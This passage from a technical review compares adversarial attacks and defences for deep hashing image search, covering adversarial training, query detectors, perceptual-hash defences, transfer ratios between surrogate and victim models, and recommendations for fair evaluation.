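| MS-COCO, clean | 57.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| MS-COCO, HAG | 14.0% | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| MS-COCO, SDHA | 12.4% | 27.2% | 35.1% |

The untargeted attack in the SAAT paper, a close relative of PgA, does more damage. Averaged over four code lengths, it leaves SAAT models with a MAP of about 40% on FLICKR-25K, 50% on NUS-WIDE and 32% on MS-COCO. Models trained with THA's defence are left with 33%, 39% and 23%, and ordinarily trained models with 15%, 12% and 11%. But against HAG on FLICKR-25K with 16 bits, THA's defence does better than SAAT, with a MAP of 41.9% compared with 38.1%.

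The next table gives t-MAP for targeted attacks, again with 32 bits and a budget of 8/255 for the gradient attacks. Each cell lists the scores for ordinary training, THA's defence and SAAT. Here, lower scores mean a better defence.

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point | 81.8 / 71.8 / 71.1 | 69.2 / 48.8 / 37.7 | 52.7 / 37.1 / 33.1 |
| DHTA | 83.5 / 73.0 / 72.3 | 70.9 / 50.4 / 38.2 | 53.4 / 37.5 / 33.3 |
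| THA | 87.8 / 78.0 / 74.4 | 73.0 / 54.9 / 38.7 | 52.9 / 43.3 / 34.4 |
| ProS-GAN | 66.4 / 49.5 / 48.4 | 74.3 / 28.9 / 33.8 | 33.3 / 23.7 / 25.3 |
| SAAT's targeted attack | 88.9 / 79.0 / 76.5 | 74.0 / 55.3 / 39.4 | 58.0 / 44.1 / 36.3 |

Yuan and colleagues don't report t-MAP for clean queries, so how much the attacks raise it is uncertain. ProS-GAN's t-MAP is a rough substitute, because its images barely affect hardened models. In the 32-bit PgA experiments, these images left the MAP of models with THA's defence within about a point of the clean score. If ProS-GAN's t-MAP is close to the clean t-MAP, the other four attacks gain only 4 to 6 points against SAAT on NUS-WIDE and 8 to 11 on MS-COCO. On FLICKR-25K they still gain 23 to 28, so an attacker there can steer many searches.

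### The price in ordinary searches

Averaged over the four code lengths, SAAT lowers clean MAP by 9 points on FLICKR-25K, 17 on NUS-WIDE and 7 on MS-COCO. The drop on NUS-WIDE is more than a fifth of the score and affects every user on every search, though Yuan and colleagues describe the decrease as slight. THA's defence lowers clean MAP by 10, 11 and 6 points on the same datasets.

Raising λ to 1 made the SAAT models more robust but worsened their results on clean images. A similar pattern appears in the PgA paper, where Wang and colleagues trained NUS-WIDE models on images altered by PgA, using nearly the same loss as SAAT.

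| Code length | Clean MAP | MAP under PgA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 70.5% | 26.7% |
| 32 bits | 68.5% | 37.7% |
| 64 bits | 62.3% | 49.7% |

The SAAT models for NUS-WIDE have about 61% clean accuracy and 50% under attack, which is close to the last row. Part of SAAT's lead over THA's defence on that dataset may therefore come from giving up more clean accuracy.

Tests on other hashing methods are better evidence for SAAT. Yuan and colleagues hardened DPSH, HashNet and CSQ models on NUS-WIDE, using four networks for each method. In all 12 cases, SAAT had a higher MAP than THA's defence, both on clean images and under their own attack. For CSQ on VGG-11, for example, SAAT scored 66.8% clean and 41.0% under attack, against 57.6% and 30.4% for THA's defence. The training set-up also matters a great deal, since THA's defence on the same kind of model scored 75.5% clean and only 14.8% under attack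 in the PgA paper.

The defences look weakest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 32 bits, THA's defence lowered clean MAP from 78.0% to 62.7%, and PgA then reduced it to 13.5%, little better than the 10% expected from a random ranking. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* reports a similar result for free adversarial training, a method that needs less computation and reuses each batch of images several times. Its most robust CSQ model scored 76.9% on clean CIFAR-10 queries, down from 85.4%. The score fell to 32.8% under an 8-step attack and to 13.0% under a 100-step attack.

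### Detecting altered queries

Those researchers concluded that it was better to leave the model alone and reject suspicious queries. Their detector, the one an operator could use to screen planted images, needs no examples of attacks. It computes three signals and rejects an image if any of them crosses a threshold set on ordinary images:

- **Distance to the results.** An untargeted attack often pushes the code into an empty region, so even the top results are many bits away.
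- **Rounding gap.** As before, outputs unusually close to +1 and −1 point to a targeted attack.
- **Change after blurring.** Blurring an altered image tends to change the network's outputs more than blurring an ordinary one.

The tests used CSQ models on ResNet50, a budget of 8/255 and the same 5% false alarm rate as the ImageNet result given earlier. The detector missed 0.4% to 1.3% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. It missed 7.5% of HAG-style untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on ImageNet, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses, because if one query in 10,000 is an attack, a detector at this rate rejects about 500 benign queries for each attack it catches.

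The detector was also tested against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker aims for a target code, so that the results are close, while keeping the outputs away from +1 and −1 and making the blurred copy produce similar outputs. With a budget of 32/255 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 95.6% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on ImageNet, but only 62.0% on NUS-WIDE and 46.5% on MS-COCO. Blurring alone caught less than 4% on every dataset. The attacker's three goals partly conflict. In the setting that best evaded the detector, the detector caught about 40% of the altered images, but only about 45% of the attempts met the attacker's objective. Detection rates may be higher for fainter changes, since a budget of 8/255 would leave the attacker less room.

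### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences mostly address related problems. Two are for cross-modal hashing, in which a text query can retrieve images and an image can retrieve text. *FPAD* (2025) uses category prototypes to generate altered samples and trains on them, much as SAAT does with its mainstay code. *DRFGD* (2026) separates an input's features into robust and vulnerable parts, then uses the robust parts to generate examples for adversarial training.

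Other defences protect perceptual hashes, which platforms use to recognise copies of a known image. Attackers of these systems want a copy to escape recognition, which is closer to an untargeted attack than to a targeted one. *DINOHash* relies on adversarial training, while *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models with provable resistance to small changes in the image.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both and found that white-box attacks defeated DINOHash every time and two CertPHash models about 94% of the time. The paper also introduces DualShield, a defense that works with existing models without retraining. DualShield slightly alters each reference image before publication so that copies match it more reliably. When someone uploads an image, it repeatedly adds random noise to the upload and the reference, then decides by majority vote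 whether they match.

Across eight hashes, DualShield cut the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. The noisy vote alone cut it to 43.8%. One of the eight, a CertPHash model, matched every pair of unrelated images, so its perfect score under DualShield means little. Without that model, the average is 13.5%. With DualShield, a hash called SSCD also failed to recognise 23.6% of ordinary edits, such as crops and rotations, up from 0.5% without the defence.

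DualShield also comes with a proof that no change with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) below about 0.3 can break a match. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a norm of about 12, so the guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those made by the attacks in this literature. Category search would need a different version of the method, because a query has no single reference image to match.

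### Universal and diffusion attacks on hardened models

Apparently no one has published a test of a universal perturbation or a diffusion attack against an adversarially trained hashing model. The SAAT and PgA experiments cover only attacks that make a separate change for each image. Huang and Shen tested HUANG against ways of cleaning the query, such as compression and smoothing, which leave the model unchanged.

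The existing results give a rough limit on how effective universal perturbations within 8/255 can be. A per-image attack could use the same perturbation on every image, so a universal perturbation can't do better than the best per-image attack within the same 8/255 bound. If PgA comes close to that best attack, a universal perturbation should leave MAP at least about as high as PgA does. This argument doesn't cover AdvHash's patch or UTAP, since both allow larger changes.

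It also does not cover DiffHash or HUANG, since neither enforces the limit. Training against small changes to individual pixels may offer little protection against the broad changes in shape and colour that a diffusion model can make. Testing DiffHash on a SAAT model, once as published and once with its changes limited to 8/255, would show how well the attack works despite the training and how much of its success depends on the larger changes.

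## Gradient and generative attacks compared, and how well each transfers

The table compares the main gradient attacks with the main generative ones, which use a trained generator or a diffusion model. All are targeted except UTAP.

| Attack | Type | Scope | Access | Target code | Cost per image | Cost beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA | Gradient | One image | White-box | Anchor code | 2,000 steps, 0.6 to 10 seconds | Codes of a few target images |
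| PTA | Gradient | One image | White-box | None, works on the ranking | A run of gradient steps | Codes of part of the database |
| NAG | Gradient with noise | One image | Surrogate | Code of one target image | 32 steps for each noise strength | A surrogate |
| AdvHash | Gradient, as a patch | One class | White-box | Anchor code | Adding the patch | One patch per pair of classes |
| UTAP | Gradient | Whole dataset | Surrogate | Opposite of the overall hash centre | Adding the pattern | 20,000 gradient calculations |
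| ProS-GAN | Generator | One image | White-box during training | Prototype code | 0.005 to 0.06 seconds | Up to 10 hours of training |
| TTA-GAN | Generator | One image | One or more surrogates | Code from IAO | One pass | Training a generator |
| HUANG | Diffusion | One image | Described as black-box, no surrogate named | Code of one target image | 30 seconds | Training two networks |
| DiffHash | Diffusion | One image | Codes from the victim or a surrogate | Code from a description | 20 seconds | Training HashAlignNet |

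An attack's speed depends more on how much of the work the attacker can reuse than on whether the attack is gradient-based or generative. The slowest attacks in the table are generative, while two of the fastest to apply, AdvHash and UTAP, use gradients.

The reported running times for THA also conflict. Liu and colleagues list 35,544 seconds of training, or about 17 seconds per image if spread over 2,100 queries. The 2023 evaluation that introduced PgA reported 0.08 seconds per image, including training, so the two groups can't have run the same procedure.

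### Four scores for one attack

The attack scores conflict even more. Four papers report a t-MAP for DHTA with 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE, and the highest is more than twice the lowest.

| Paper | Victim model | Access | Results counted | Clean | DHTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | VGG-11 with a hashing layer | White-box | 5,000 | 36.03% | 85.66% | 49.63 |
| Wang and colleagues (ProS-GAN) | DPSH on VGG-11 | White-box | All | 55.67% | 75.65% | 19.98 |
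| Huang and Shen | DPSH, network not named | Described as black-box | Not stated | 46.39% | 48.42% | 2.03 |
| Liu and colleagues | CSQ on ResNet-50 | Not stated | 5,000 | 26.70% | 36.13% | 9.43 |

All four papers set the perturbation budget at about 8/255, so it explains little of the difference in their results. The victim model does not explain the gap between the first two rows either. Bai and colleagues trained their victim model with DPH, the pairwise loss method from the HAG paper. When Wang and colleagues ran DHTA against a VGG-11 model trained with DPH, the attack gained 19.7 points, almost the same as against DPSH.

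That leaves the scoring and the choice of queries and targets. Counting more results can shrink an attack's measured gain by raising the score before the attack and lowering the score after it. Suppose a database holds ten images, five of them trucks, and a clean query ranks the trucks 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th. An attack moves them to ranks 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. If only the first three results count, average precision rises from 0.33 to 1. If all ten count, it rises from 0.45 to only 0.80, because the trucks still at ranks 8 and 10 lower the score. The gain is then about half as large.

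In the ProS-GAN experiments, DHTA was nearly as strong as it could be, achieving 88% of the gain from searching with the anchor code itself.

The gain in the third row is only 2 points, probably because the attack lacked access to the target network. DHTA achieved a similar gain on this dataset when it was built on a different network from the one it attacked.

The fourth row is harder to explain, because Liu and colleagues counted 5,000 results, as Bai and colleagues did. Their CSQ model was also not especially resistant to gradients, since PTA gained 46 points against it. In their second comparison, DHTA scored 57.4% against DPSH, nearly 8 points below the clean score of 65.3%, although a working white-box attack should not make the target harder to find. The baseline may come from a different set-up, or DHTA may have been run on a surrogate model or with poor settings.

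### The transfer ratio

Subtracting the clean score removes one source of confusion, but the same gain can be large on one victim model and small on another. A transfer ratio allows for this by comparing the transferred attack with the same attack built directly on the victim:

transfer ratio = (gain of the transferred attack on the victim) / (gain of the attack built on the victim)

For an untargeted attack, the gain is the fall in MAP. A ratio of 100% means that using a surrogate did not weaken the attack. The table shows the calculation for two pairs of models, using Wang and colleagues' results on NUS-WIDE and Tang and colleagues' results on CASIA-WebFace.

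| Surrogate and victim | Attack | Transferred gain | Gain when built on the victim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit AlexNet to 12-bit VGG-11 | ProS-GAN | 64.35 − 55.51 = 8.84 | 77.73 − 55.51 = 22.22 | 40% |
| 32-bit AlexNet to 12-bit VGG-11 | DHTA | 55.98 − 55.51 = 0.47 | 74.04 − 55.51 = 18.53 | 3% |
| 64-bit ResNet34 to 64-bit VGG19 | UTAP | 86.33 − 27.25 = 59.08 | 86.33 − 5.13 = 81.20 | 73% |
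| 64-bit ResNet34 to 64-bit VGG19 | AdvHash | 86.33 − 64.09 = 22.24 | 86.33 − 6.38 = 79.95 | 28% |

These figures do not show that UTAP transfers better than ProS-GAN, because the datasets, networks and budgets all differ and UTAP is untargeted, which is easier.

In image classification, targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and reran them under common settings. They tested untargeted and targeted versions of five methods that transform the image before each gradient step. Average success was 73% to 91% for the untargeted versions and 18% to 57% for the targeted ones, even though the targeted versions ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

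A weak attack can also have a high ratio, so a high ratio is useful to an attacker only if the gain is large. In the ResNet34 to VGG19 test, CWDM, one of the attacks that Tang and colleagues adapted as baselines, has the highest ratio, 93%, but it leaves MAP at 70%, while UTAP leaves it at 27%. CWDM loses little in transfer because it has little effect even when built on the victim, where it leaves MAP at 69%.

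### Code length, hashing method, network and training data

Averaging the ratio over many pairs of models shows which differences between models most hinder transfer. The figures for DHTA and ProS-GAN come from all the pairs in the ProS-GAN transfer tests, and those for HUANG come from Huang and Shen's tests on NUS-WIDE. The AdvHash and UTAP figures come from ResNet50 and VGG16 models trained on CASIA-WebFace with CSQ and HashNet.

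| Difference between surrogate and victim | DHTA | ProS-GAN | HUANG | AdvHash | UTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 88% | 86% | 81% | at least 48% | at least 88% |
| Hashing method | – | – | – | 40% | 79% |
| Network | 2% | 33% | – | 6% | 54% |
| Network and hashing method | – | – | – | 6% | 53% |

(Tang and colleagues built no perturbations on 32-bit models. The two minimums assume that one built there would have lowered MAP to 1/28, the level of a random ranking.)

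Attacks transfer best across code lengths, less well across hashing methods, and worst across networks. When the network differs, also changing the hashing method barely reduces transfer further. The order is the same for UTAP and AdvHash, although the evidence for placing hashing method in the middle comes from only two hashing methods and two networks. The AdvHash average for code length also covers a wide range, from about 12% on ResNet50 to 84% on VGG16.

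In all these tests, the surrogate learned from the same dataset as the victim, which a real attacker usually can't arrange. The nearest evidence on transfer between datasets comes from Li and colleagues' universal attack on image search without hashing. Their patterns built on ordinary ImageNet networks kept 58% of the effect on an AlexNet model fine-tuned on landmarks and 45% on a VGG-16 model. Those victims had started as copies of the surrogates, so an independently trained model would probably be harder to attack. A search company's model is likely to differ from the surrogate in data, categories and network at once.

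### Why some attacks transfer

The transfer ratios are further evidence against Tang and colleagues' explanation that UTAP works because of shared hash centres. When the network changes, UTAP keeps 48% of its effect within CSQ and 60% within HashNet, which, unlike CSQ, has no preset centres.

The idea that generators learn features of a whole category fits the ProS-GAN results better. But the tests compare ProS-GAN with DHTA, a plain gradient attack. DHTA doesn't use momentum, random image transformations or any of the other techniques that researchers have long used to help gradient attacks transfer between classifiers. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues shows how much difference these techniques can make. The table gives average success on classifiers, over eight ordinary networks and five defences.

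| Type of attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient attack | 27.7% | 14.8% |
| Best gradient attack with transformed images | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| Best generator | 75.1% | 46.8% |
| Diffusion attack | 48.2% | – |

Generators appear much stronger than a simple gradient attack but weaker than the best one. Even without transformed images, the best untargeted gradient attack averaged 77.5%, slightly more than the best generator. (The generators may not all have used the same surrogate, since some did better on other networks than on ResNet-50, the review's default.) ProS-GAN's lead over DHTA may therefore be due as much to DHTA's weakness as to the strength of generators.

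Hashing may not follow the same pattern, though, since momentum and random transformations barely helped with vulnerable pairs in the NAG tests.

Noise is the best supported of the proposed explanations. On classifiers, a momentum attack averaged 38.3%, and a version that also used gradients from random points near the image averaged 52.7%. The attack with 77.5% also looks for a region where small shifts in the pixels barely weaken it, which is close to what NAG does. However, sampling nearby points requires computing more gradients at every step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

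ProS-GAN may lead DHTA partly because the two attacks' changes to the image are not equally visible. Visibility also differs between HUANG and DHTA, as HUANG's average pixel change on NUS-WIDE is 1.7 times as large as DHTA's.

The comparison between UTAP and AdvHash has a similar problem, because the two attacks were not equally free to change the image. Tang and colleagues write that they limited all perturbations to 16/255, and they set the scale of the AdvHash patch to 0.05. If the limit also applied to the patch, AdvHash could change only a small part of the image, and no pixel by more than UTAP could. If it did not, AdvHash could make far larger changes in that small area.

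The evidence on how well diffusion attacks transfer is contradictory. DiffHash outperformed every rival on all five unfamiliar networks, but Liu and colleagues don't report its scores when it is built on each of those networks, so its transfer ratio is unknown. On classifiers, the diffusion attack in the review did worse than the best generator and gradient attacks, which the reviewers attribute to its emphasis on keeping the change hard to see.

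### What a fair test requires

Weak baselines are a problem in research on classifiers too. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than an older one under the same settings. Two of the newer attacks averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, against 52.7% for the older one. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong competing attacks.

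They recommend first using the same budget, dataset and victim models for every attack. They also advise comparing attacks within a category, such as gradient attacks with each other, and then testing whether methods from different categories work together. For hashing, this would mean adding momentum, random transformations and noise to DHTA before comparing it with ProS-GAN, and training both towards the same target code.

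Transfer tests should also use more varied victim models. Those for ProS-GAN, NAG, UTAP and DiffHash all use convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbouring areas of an image. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, are harder to fool. In tests on classifiers, the best generator fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, 98.8% of the time but a vision transformer only 53.5% of the time. The hashing results may overstate how well the attacks would work on newer models.

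Another recommendation is to save altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Many experimenters pass unrounded decimal values straight to the victim model, but a real attacker has to send a file, which rounds every value to one of 256 levels. This rounding may matter for DHTA, which changes values by only about two levels on average. Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, because many recent attacks transfer better by using many more gradient calculations.

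No test can cover every possible surrogate, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest choosing a few that differ in how closely they resemble the victim. They measure this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when two networks represent the same images as similar to one another. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. A tester would pick at least one surrogate scoring above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35, and preferably five or more in all.

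CKA suits hashing because it compares relations between images, not individual bits. But similarity alone can't explain how well attacks transfer, because CKA gives the same score in both directions while transfer can differ. In the ProS-GAN tests, attacks built on VGG-11 had an average transfer ratio of 48% on ResNet-18, while the ratio for attacks built on ResNet-18 was only 20% on VGG-11. A tester would therefore need to measure transfer from each surrogate as well as its similarity to the victim.

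### Tests on live search services

The experiments described here include no published success rate for a targeted attack on a live search service. Bai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Huang and Shen, and Liu and colleagues all attacked hashing models in their own experimental set-ups, as did Tang and colleagues with UTAP. Xiao and Wang measured NAG's success rates on HashNet models they had trained. For TOAP, UTAP's successor, the researchers sent photos through three social networks but then ran the searches on their own models.

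Li and colleagues ran the only live test, trying their untargeted universal perturbation on Google Images. The test does not show whether the service uses hash codes.

A live test of a targeted attack would need three versions of each query: the original, the adversarial image, and a copy of the original with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. The attack would count as successful only if the adversarial image returned clearly more pictures of the chosen category than either of the others. Counting how many results changed, as in the Google Images trial, would not be enough.
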